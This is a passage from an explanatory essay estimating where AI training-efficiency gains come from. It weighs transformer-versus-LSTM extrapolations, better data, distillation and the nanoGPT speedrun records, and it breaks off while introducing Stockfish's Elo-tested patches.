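This slow rate applies only to the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted, at one training scale. A developer who stopped scaling at 10^24 FLOP would start with a different set of useful methods. Forethought argues that larger runs could allow new kinds of improvement, so past progress at 10^18 FLOP may poorly predict future progress at a much larger fixed scale.

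### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the experiments used about 2×10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The paper's first version gives 1.3×10^22 FLOP for the typical notable model of 2023. The 3,360x figure therefore depends on the fitted lines staying straight for almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic in its essay and reports that the researchers had little computation available.

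Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result of such a long extrapolation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Under the formula, raising the LSTM's exponent by 0.01 divides the extrapolated gain over five orders of magnitude by roughly ten, and lowering it by the same amount multiplies the gain by roughly ten.

The log shares vary much less than the total. If everything else contributes 2.6x, the two large changes account for about 85 percent of a 485x total and 91 percent of a 35,860x total, so they would make up most of the *reconstructed* gain even if the exponents were far off. Concluding that they explain most of the field's actual progress also requires the total to be about right.

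The paper's revision shows this sensitivity. The first version reported a gain of 6,930x for 2023, the product of 725x from the switch to an early transformer and the same 3.7x and 2.6x for the rest. The current version halves the 725x to 352x, probably mainly because it includes larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. Within the range of the experiments, the gain rose slightly, from 26x to 29x at a loss of 4.4, so the extrapolated gain must have fallen because the fitted slopes moved closer together. The ICML 2026 abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives 6,930x.

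LSTM tuning is another weak point. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning at every size could improve the LSTM's exponent. *Running Fast Standing Still*, a newsletter article on weak baselines in machine learning, recounts that the 1997 LSTM design beat newer language models once researchers tuned its settings.

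They did take some care over the LSTM baseline. In a small test, they removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They also chose a single-layer LSTM because it had a steeper slope than a two-layer one and did better at both the smallest and largest sizes they tested.

The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which probably favours the LSTM. A transformer's direct access to earlier text should help more in long passages, where an LSTM has to compress thousands of tokens into its running summary. The transformer's advantage in the long documents that modern models handle could therefore be larger than these experiments suggest.

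Evidence from other studies is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, but several other studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found in a careful study by Porian and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and a different tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). Exponents evidently depend on more than the architecture, so the gap between two architectures may differ on other data.

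Ho and colleagues found that records of past models include too few frontier models trained at substantially different amounts of computation, so these records are unlikely to settle the question. The most convincing test would be to repeat the LSTM comparison at 10^20 FLOP or more. If the gap kept widening at the predicted rate, it would be several hundredfold at that scale.

### The unexplained 6.5x

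Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 22,000x is about 6.5 times the 3,360x that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Gundlach and colleagues left out two likely contributors, better tokenisers and better data, because the evidence was too uncertain. They quote 1.68x for tokenisers and up to 3x for data. Including both at full value would raise their total to about 17,000x and leave only 1.3x unexplained. The two large changes' share of the total gain, measured in logs, would fall from 88 to 74 percent. If the whole 6.5x gap came from small improvements that nobody has measured, their share would be 72 percent.

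So it is difficult to overturn the result by adding missing small gains, provided that the LSTM is the right starting point. But a close match with 22,000x would be weak confirmation, because almost any reconstruction would fall within that estimate's uncertainty range. Its halving times of 14.3 and 4.5 months correspond to about 340x and 100 million x over ten years.

### Mixture-of-experts models

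The 2x allowance for mixture-of-experts models may be too low, and the gain may not be constant. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these models because such models are hard to train well at small sizes. They based the 2x on several published comparisons, some of which found smaller gains. They mention that newer ways of scaling these models might produce scale-dependent gains, but consider those methods outside the period they studied.

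Forethought cites two papers with much larger estimates, of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates conflict, since the larger gain appears at the smaller scale, but in both papers the advantage over a dense transformer keeps growing with computation.

Differences in experimental design may explain the lower estimates. Mixture-of-experts and dense models need different balances between training text and active parameters (the ones used for each token). A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the forum post that announced the paper, argues that a fair comparison should give both models the same amount of computation and each its own best balance. Studies that train one dense model as an afterthought will underestimate the difference between the two kinds of model.

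Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the reconstructed total to about 11,800x, within a factor of two of 22,000x. It would also move most of "everything else" into the scale-dependent group. Three large innovations would then account for about 97 percent of the total by log share, and the small changes in the ablations for the other 3 percent. This would considerably strengthen the case for a few large innovations and explain more of the progress since 2017, but it depends on choosing the 7x estimate over the lower ones.

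### Reasoning training as a large gain

The reconstruction covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out the use of reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. This may be the largest single innovation since the transformer. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x in efficiency on difficult science and mathematics tests such as GPQA and MATH.

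The 10x estimate covers only training computation. A reasoning model produces much more text for each answer, so it takes more computation to run, and the saving shrinks if a company uses it to answer many questions. The estimate also comes from tests with clear right answers, where this kind of training probably works best.

Other post-training changes also look large compared with the small improvements in pre-training. Davidson and colleagues (2023), whose work is included in Epoch AI's list of estimates, usually found gains of 5x to 30x for individual post-training innovations. But nobody has measured how much these gains overlap, and multiplying them could exaggerate their combined effect even more than it did for the transformer's components.

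The gain from reasoning training may grow with scale, but this is uncertain. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward when a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts. Forethought adds that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

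Nobody has produced a curve of compute-equivalent gain against training computation for reasoning training, like the one for transformers and LSTMs. Forethought explains that this would be difficult because reasoning training comes last, after several other stages that also affect the result, and because its main benefit may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

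Growing computation can also explain only part of recent progress. Epoch AI observed in a February 2026 essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. An old innovation whose benefit rises with computation would have added little that year. A new one, such as reasoning training, could have contributed, but Epoch AI considers better data the more likely explanation.

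## The case that better data accounts for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers and LSTMs on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he proposes dividing progress into computation, algorithms and data, because forecasters usually call everything except computation "algorithmic".

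He uses "better data" to mean text closer to the tasks people want models to do, which in practice often means the benchmarks. Developers used to train on web pages with very little selection. They now filter those pages, generate synthetic text with other models, and pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. For reinforcement learning, they build copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb where a model can practise. He argues that the core training methods barely changed over the same period, at least between 2022 and 2024.

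His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which performs far better even though he describes their architectures and training methods as practically identical. But he says Qwen3's dataset was also larger, and training on more text takes more computation. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that extra computation.

Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, the same change in data helps a lot on a mathematics test and hurts on a test of internet trivia. A compute-equivalent gain from data therefore means little unless the test is specified.

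He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data. Each has revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it comes from large AI companies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Companies evidently expect a benefit, but their spending doesn't show how much computation the data saves.

Millidge calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and suggests an experiment to test his claim. Researchers would train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, using the same amount of compute each time.

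### Crossing model recipes with datasets

A year later, Patel and Han ran a larger version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differed in optimisers, position encodings, normalisation and other details.

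The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web. Its developers filtered it with a classifier, a small model trained to pick out text that improves performance.

Patel and Han could not fairly compare losses on one fixed dataset because the models had trained on different text. They instead used OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The gains per year and log shares below come from their results.

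| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 66% |
| Better model recipes | 3.7x | 1.24x | 34% |

Patel and Han divide 12.0 by 3.7 and describe the result as 3.24 times more gain from data. On a log scale, data contributed only 1.9 times as much. Dividing the multipliers exaggerates the difference, increasingly so over time. If both trends continued for another six years, the gains would be 144x and 13.7x, and their ratio would rise to 10.5, although data's log share would still be 66 percent.

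They also modeled each score at 3.16×10^18 FLOP as the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect. This model explains 88 percent of the variance, so better data mostly helped whichever recipe they used it with. They ran each combination in this grid only once, so the other 12 percent could be chance or a real interaction between data and recipes.

Even if the effects on scores add, the savings in computation may not multiply. The two separate gains multiply to 44x, but Patel and Han's estimate for both changes together is 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data's log share of that 15x is 52 percent when the recipe gain is counted in full and data gets the remainder, and 92 percent when the data gain is counted in full. The 66 percent figure is within this range but isn't precise.

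An earlier guess by Byrnes gives data a similar share. Comparing GPT-2 with nanochat, he attributed a factor of 8 to better data and a factor of 5 to learning algorithms, which makes data 56 percent of their combined gain on a log scale. GPT-2 also learned from pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational content. Both comparisons use small models and tests of knowledge and reasoning, where educational text should help most.

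### What the small runs leave out

Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and their public datasets don't include the expert answers that AI companies buy. The 12.0x gain therefore omits much of what Millidge considers important. Patel and Han also did limited tuning, so some combinations may have performed below their best.

The small scale probably also hides the value of having more text. A run of 10^19 FLOP in Chinchilla proportions would train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than OpenWebText contains. At 5×10^26 FLOP, close to the largest recent pre-training runs, the same proportions require about 41 trillion tokens, or 4,500 times as much as OpenWebText. A developer with only the 2019 dataset could not make good use of that much computation.

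Small runs also understate the benefit of better recipes, as Patel and Han acknowledge. They argue that model research may have mattered mainly by making large training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, the signals that adjust the parameters can become too large or too small to be useful, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Better normalisation and initialisation help keep the signals usable, and FlashAttention, a more efficient way to calculate attention on a chip, helps with memory and speed.

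These problems are mild at 10^19 FLOP, so fixing them adds little to the gain measured in the experiment. If an old recipe fails completely in a large run, no amount of extra computation will let it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. The 3.7x estimate could therefore be far too low for the largest models.

### Test scores and loss

Redwood Research suggests that better data may improve test scores much more than loss. Training on selected educational pages makes a model better at exam questions but can leave it no better, or even worse, at predicting ordinary web text. Data could therefore explain much of the gain of 6x or 10x a year that researchers estimate from benchmarks, but less of the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from loss.

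This also makes Patel and Han's result easier to reconcile with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who allowed at most a 3x gain from data and measured progress by loss. Ho and colleagues found that most of the gain in their records came from using data more efficiently. But Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because the error ranges were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

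OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the losses of the company's base models on its own private code, a measure that is harder to improve by training for exams. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and more recently to 0.76. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year.

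Better data might explain this acceleration, since adding more or better code to the training text would help a model predict code. Practice questions written for benchmarks are unlikely to explain it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, but doesn't say how much of that research was about data.

### Filtering at larger scales

A developer loses little by filtering its data when it has more text than it has the computation to train on, but discarding text does more harm as computation grows. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and repeated the text when a run needed more.

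One experiment compared a 670-million-token sample of unfiltered text with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter only required a page to contain common English words, and kept about half the text. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent. Training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results with little computation, but the best results with enough computation if the model had at least 330 million parameters. The measure was loss on three other collections of text. Trends on benchmarks were similar but noisier.

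Even deliberately damaged text helped large models. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words shuffled into random order. Most of these mixtures eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, but the smallest model did worse with them. Shuffled words still show which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large model, unlike a small one, has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learns from good text.

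The computation needed to make filtering unnecessary rises quickly with the supply of text. For a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text began to outperform RefinedWeb, another filtered version, after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes with 2 billion tokens, and about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP for an archive of 240 trillion tokens.

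That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest recent runs, and the projection extends to an archive 24,000 times larger than their biggest sample. So filtering probably still helps in the largest runs, though less than in small ones. Its benefit shrinks as computation grows relative to the available text, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation.

Developers already have reasons to filter less strictly. DCLM-Baseline, filtered from the full archive, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion to match Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Patel and Han add that frontier developers train on up to 100 times more text than that ratio would require, because this makes models cheaper to run. With a strictly filtered dataset, they would have to repeat the same text dozens of times, which works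 worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

The 12.0x gain from data may not carry over to large runs. Filtering should contribute less at that scale, and collecting more text should contribute more. Nobody has repeated the experiment at a scale where both effects would be visible.

### Distillation and the teacher's computation

Epoch AI considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example trained on the output of BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and used about 3 percent of the training computation.

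This looks like a gain of about 33x, but it leaves out the computation spent on BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Suppose training a teacher costs 1 unit of computation and training a student costs 0.03. The first student brings the total to 1.03, so it saves nothing. If developers train n students, each of which would otherwise have needed a full-sized run, the gain is

n / (1 + 0.03n)

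Distillation saves a lot of computation when many developers can reuse one teacher model. The gain is 7.7x with ten student models and 25x with a hundred, before counting the computation needed to generate the teacher's output. Distillation doesn't by itself let anyone build a more capable model than the teacher with the same computation.

Companies can get a teacher model's output cheaply. In *What I learned this week*, a set of rough notes on his website, Patel calculates that a trillion tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million at the listed price, though he doesn't know whether a trillion would be enough. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, smaller companies can multiply their effective computation severalfold by training on such output. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek,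 Moonshot and MiniMax did so illicitly.

Distillation is a good explanation for rapid catch-up, including some of the 16x to 60x a year that MIRI calculated. Byrnes also thinks it is the main reason that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen by about 3x a year. But distillation can't explain everything, since Epoch AI notes that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

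In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel infers that data must be driving progress from how quickly competitors catch up. Open models trail the best closed models by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its training settings or small changes to its architecture that way. This is weak evidence, because companies also learn methods from published papers and from staff they hire away from rivals. Easy copying is also a better explanation of how followers catch up than of how the leaders got ahead.

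Developers can make synthetic data without a larger teacher model by having a model generate mathematics problems and keeping only the answers that a program can verify. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a similar process, in which the model tries a task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the successful attempts. On this view, the roughly 10x gain from early reasoning models counts as data progress. Millidge lists the same innovation as the main algorithmic improvement of recent years, though he adds that it depends heavily on data. Estimates of data's share of progress since 2024 will depend a lot on whether researchers classify such gains as data or algorithmic progress.

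### Small filters and large changes of source

The gain from data could come from many small improvements or a few large ones, and there is little evidence on which. Patel and Han's 12.0x gain averages 1.51x a year, but each year's dataset combines many changes.

Filtering looks like a series of small steps. RefinedWeb combines separate rules, including ones for language, repetition and common words. DCLM-Baseline applies these rules, then removes duplicate pages and filters the rest with a classifier. Developers can test each filter by training a model with and without it, which is why some researchers expect AI systems to be good at this work.

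The gain from each new filter is hard to establish, however. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes one that clearly beat random selection on eight tasks, in tests with Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens. The comparison with the filter behind FineWeb-Edu was inconclusive because the two methods used different language models to judge text quality. Multiplying together the filters' advantages over random selection would greatly overstate progress, since many filters probably remove the same bad pages.

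New sources of data are rarer than improvements to existing ones, and they look larger. Developers went from pages linked on Reddit to the whole web, then added text generated by models, answers written by experts, and environments for reinforcement learning. Each new source allowed many smaller improvements, as each new cracking process did in oil refining.

Expert data is hard to fit into either category. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel describes job listings for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who draft securities filings, and consultants who write market research. He estimates that each skill needs at least hundreds of experts. These datasets probably improve mainly the skills they cover, so their gains don't multiply as general efficiency gains do. A 2x gain in legal drafting and a 2x gain in market research don't combine into a 4x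 gain in either. Thousands of such datasets can make a model useful for many more tasks and raise its average benchmark score considerably, without making it more efficient at learning new ones.

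## What the nanoGPT speedrun shows about the size of individual gains

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time on eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres. The rules fix the training text, so better data cannot explain the gains. Contestants publish the code behind every record, so anyone can check how much time each change saved. Between May 2024 and mid-2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 80 seconds.

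### The contest and its rules

The speedrun's target, a loss of 3.28 on a public collection of web text called FineWeb, comes from Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. His model had 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the batch size or the low-level code, but not the text. Loss varies by chance between runs, so they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the average is 3.28 or lower. Changes that only make the code faster are exempt from this test, since they shouldn't affect the loss.

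Each record builds on the code of the previous one, so the individual speedups multiply exactly to the total speedup. This avoids the problem with ablations, where gains measured separately can overlap. The order of the changes still affects how much credit each one gets, since a change may look large only because it was added before another that would have produced the same speedup.

### METR's classification

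By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, and the time was down to 1.43 minutes, 31x faster than the baseline. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. In April, a METR researcher classified the records, reviewing each code change with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researcher rated how non-obvious each idea was and identified where it came from.

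The first rating has four levels. Shallow changes include upgrading a library or tuning a setting. Moderate changes adapt a known technique in a way that requires expertise. A deep change is a novel idea or an unexpected borrowing from another field. A breakthrough is new research that other developers widely adopt.

Shallow and moderate changes together produced about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89 percent of the gain on a log scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs produced the remaining factor of about 1.5x. But a shallow change can still produce a large gain. Record 12 cut the time by 30 percent and consisted mostly of switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention. The top level is also biased toward older ideas, since a technique from early 2026 has had little time to spread.

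The second rating gives these results:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3 | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | Skip connections in a pattern from U-net, an image-processing network | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimiser | 1.6x | 14% |

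Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Contestants apparently spent the early months catching up with published research and later had to find more of their own ideas.

### How unequal the gains are

Spread evenly over 76 improvements, a 31x speedup comes to about 4.6 percent each. The actual gains were far from even. The record times in *Modded-NanoGPT* put these five at the top:

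| Record | Main changes | Speedup | Log share of the 31x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New activation function, normalisation and two other changes | 1.47x | 11% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43x | 10% |
| 12 | FlexAttention with a much longer context | 1.43x | 10% |
| 9 | Extra skip connections and two other changes | 1.32x | 8% |
| 3 | Muon | 1.26x | 7% |

These five records account for 47 percent of the total gain on a log scale, and the largest ten account for 63 percent. All ten came in the first seven months. No record reached 2x, which Amodei would call a medium gain, and only the five in the table exceeded 1.2x, which he calls small.

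Later gains were much smaller. In a July 2026 analysis of 82 records, METR found that none after record 19 contributed more than 8 percent. Those 63 records produced a combined speedup of 2.3x, an average of about 1.3 percent each. A lab that found only gains of this size would need about a hundred a year to reach Amodei's 4x.

The record has kept falling in small steps since then. Three students cut it from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May, and a June post listed on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reported that an AI-driven effort had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

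However, a single record can combine several ideas. If the four changes in record 5 contributed equally, each was worth only 1.10x. A second track of the contest, for a model of about 350 million parameters, provides a more extreme example. Its first new record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a gain of 12x, by applying what contestants had already learned on the smaller model. Anyone who saw only that track would wrongly conclude that one huge innovation had produced nearly all the progress.

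### The invention of Muon

Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, and Jeremy Bernstein introduced the optimiser Muon in October 2024. Common optimisers such as AdamW adjust each parameter separately. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across directions, so the layer also learns in directions that would otherwise hardly change.

Linear algebra splits an update matrix G into U·S·Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of each direction (the singular values). Muon replaces G with roughly U·Vᵀ, in which every direction has a strength of about 1. Computing the split exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon first scales the matrix down and then applies a polynomial five times. Each application changes a strength σ to

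3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵

In a weak direction, σ rises from 0.1 to 0.34 after one application and to 0.99 after two, then varies between about 0.7 and 1.1. Jordan and his collaborators found that this inexactness did little harm, so they chose coefficients that raise small values quickly.

Much of Muon is older than the nanoGPT speedrun, although METR counts it as an invention of the speedrun. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition dataset. Bernstein and Newhouse had suggested the polynomial method in a 2024 draft about the older optimiser Shampoo, and the basic iteration dates from 1933.

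Muon's share of the credit also depends on which changes count as part of Muon. The first version gave a 1.26x speedup. Within two weeks, an improved version added 1.12x and dividing its calculations among the eight chips added another 1.16x. Counting all three gives 1.63x and doubles Muon's log share from 7 to 14 percent. The same problem arose with Enos's refining processes. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, such as Kimi K2.

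### Failed attempts and borrowed research

The official history lists only successes, but *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes the work behind the 0.6-second improvement in May 2026. The three students, who were taking a course at Yale, tried ideas on a couple of dozen branches of the code. About a third of the ideas failed in a single run. The rest needed repeated runs because the loss varied by about 0.0014 by chance, which made smaller effects hard to detect.

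The change that worked adjusts the output of the attention layers and takes about 15 lines of code. It improved the model enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps. In the students' tests, dropping those steps saved 1.64 seconds, but the extra calculations added about 1.1 seconds, leaving a net saving of about 0.5 seconds.

Gains this small are close to the limit of what the contest can verify. Records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had an average loss of 3.281, slightly above the target. They were exempt from testing because they changed only the speed of the code. The organisers kept them, and Jordan thinks he caused the error when he retimed an earlier record. In the students' runs, a loss difference of 0.001 corresponded to about half a percent of training time, compared with the roughly 0.4 percent that records 23 and 24 each saved.

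METR estimates that contributors now spend about 16 hours of work on each 1 percent improvement, most of it on ideas that fail. One contributor worked for about 20 hours on a single record before seeing any sign of success. METR's very rough estimate for all 82 records is 1,650 hours. It is based on two interviews and on AI-generated figures, which matched the contributors' own only weakly.

This total mostly excludes the cost of developing imported ideas. Before record 19, a 1 percent speedup cost about $200 in labour, compared with $2,500 later, because other researchers had already done most of the work. METR also estimates that inventing a change takes about eight times as much effort per percent as importing one. A laboratory that already has the best methods has less published work to borrow, so the later records are probably a better guide to its costs.

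Those later records support the view that small gains are plentiful. METR found that the labour needed to cut training time by 1 percent stayed roughly constant while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although it doubts this would hold over a wider range. Progress was less steady over calendar time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell quickly. One contributor set nine of the sixteen records between mid-July and early October, so the pause may have been due more to who was working on the problem than to a shortage of ideas.

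### Time, computation and scale

The speedrun measures training time, but compute-equivalent gains measure FLOP, so they exclude speedups from running calculations faster. Hans Gundlach, the first author of the ablation study of transformers and LSTMs, asked AI models to estimate the FLOP used in each record run. His *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) reports that FLOP fell almost as much as time, so running calculations faster accounted for only about 1.1x of the speedup.

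This seems too low, because several records did little except speed up the code. Records 6, 7 and 10 divided Muon's work among the chips, upgraded the PyTorch library and stored some numbers with fewer bits. Their combined speedup was 1.33x. But other changes presumably made the code slower per FLOP, and contestants then recovered the lost speed, much as Byrnes says engineers do when clusters grow.

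The speedrun can't show how a gain changes with scale, because the model and the target loss stay the same. Its baseline is also already a transformer, the largest innovation in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Some ideas fail only because the run is short. djdumpling found that several optimisers needed more than 1,500 steps to build up useful averages, which is longer than the whole run.

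Even so, the speedrun's gains are hard to reconcile with the reconstruction. Contestants reduced the FLOP needed by about 28x by modifying a transformer, while in the reconstruction everything except the transformer itself and Chinchilla proportions contributes only 2.6x. This is partly because the reconstruction stops in 2023, before Muon existed. But Gundlach still finds a gap when he compares the two for 2019 to 2023. The experiments give 2.85x for that period, while the speedrun's average rate gives 6.77x. He suspects that some speedrun gains don't work in larger models or are too closely fitted to the benchmark. He also thinks the experiments likely missed some innovations.

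The missing gains could matter a good deal at small scale. At 10^18 FLOP, the two large innovations account for about 60x of the reconstructed 155x gain, and smaller changes account for the remaining 2.6x. Replacing that 2.6x with the speedrun's 28x would raise the smaller changes' share of the total gain, measured in logarithms, from 19 to about 45 percent. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, since some of the 28x may be useful only in this contest. The share would also fall in larger runs as the transformer's advantage grew.

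### The longer fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Whitfill and Gundlach have both extended the record back to 2019. METR cites Whitfill's estimate of a 707x speedup on fixed hardware, which includes the speedrun's gains, and Gundlach's estimate of a 75x cut in cost. Gundlach's figure appears to be the fall from about $50,000 for the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 to $672 for Karpathy's replication in 2024, so it includes cheaper hardware and leaves out the speedrun.

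They agree much better on FLOP. Both find that it fell by 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or 27x to 41x over seven years. Gundlach's 1.61x a year matches the speedrun's entire FLOP saving if that saving is spread over the seven years since GPT-2, although contestants found it in two. This may be partly because the early records mostly used research published since 2019. Over the contest alone, training time fell by a factor of about 6.6 a year, but by only about 2 a year after record 19.

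Gundlach notes that 1.61x is suspiciously close to the 1.58x a year he gets from the ablation experiments at 10^18 FLOP. The match is probably a coincidence, because most of the 1.58x comes from replacing the LSTM, which contributes nothing to the 1.61x.

Whitfill's 707x gain leaves a factor of 17 to 26 to be explained by running the calculations faster. Gundlach finds only about 2.5x from this source, most of it from before the contest. The choice of hardware may explain much of the difference. Code from 2019 would probably leave an H100 mostly idle, and fixing that counts as software progress if both runs are compared on the same hardware. A comparison of actual costs uses the chips on which the original run was done, so some of the same improvement counts as better hardware.

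More recent figures come from Karpathy's nanochat, which Byrnes compared with GPT-2. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 chips for a week. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

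Byrnes's tentative split of the resulting 600x, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, can be compared with Gundlach's figures for the 2024 replication:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Log share of the 600x | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% | about 10x |
| Better data | 8x | 33% | about 3x, including fewer repeated passes |
| Learning algorithms | 5x | 25% | no separate estimate |
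| Tuning and better use of chips | 2.5x | 14% | about 2.25x |

Gundlach's and Byrnes's hardware estimates differ partly because they use different figures for an H100's speed. Gundlach uses 1,979 trillion operations a second, which the chip can reach only with 8-bit numbers or a sparse format. Its peak for ordinary 16-bit training is about half that. Using the lower figure would reduce his hardware gain to between 5x and 6x, close to Byrnes's, and double the remaining gain attributed to better use of chips.

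The 2024 replication also helps check Byrnes's figure for data. It used the same type of chip as nanochat and similar educational web text, so most of the later fall in cost from $672 to $73 presumably came from learning algorithms and tuning. That is about 9x in less than two years, which is compatible with the 12.5x that Byrnes attributes to those two sources over the whole period. But if better data had cut the cost by only 3x by 2024, and nanochat uses similar text, his estimate of 8x for data looks too high. Using 3x instead would reduce data's log share of the non-hardware gain from 45 to 24 percent.

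The 3x is uncertain, though, because OpenAI never published how many passes it made through GPT-2's training text. Gundlach assumes 10, while other estimates range from 12 to 100, and he accepts that his figure for GPT-2's computation could be wrong by a factor of three. He thinks the same amount of better text would have cut the computation by 2x to 4x, and that OpenAI could have achieved much of the remaining reduction by collecting more text of the same quality instead of repeating what it had.

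## How chess engines improved through small tested patches

Stockfish, a free chess engine (a program that chooses moves), has a much longer history of small gains than the nanoGPT speedrun, which has fewer than a hundred records. Since 2013, its developers have tested changes by playing the new version against the old one in thousands of games. In 2020 they replaced the engine's hand-written scoring formula with a small neural network, which helped far more than any ordinary change. Its history therefore includes many small gains and a large one, all measured on the same scale.

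### Elo ratings

The Elo scale expresses a difference in playing strength as an expected result. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64 percent, while a lead of 1 point gives 50.14 percent, or about one and a half extra wins in a thousand games.

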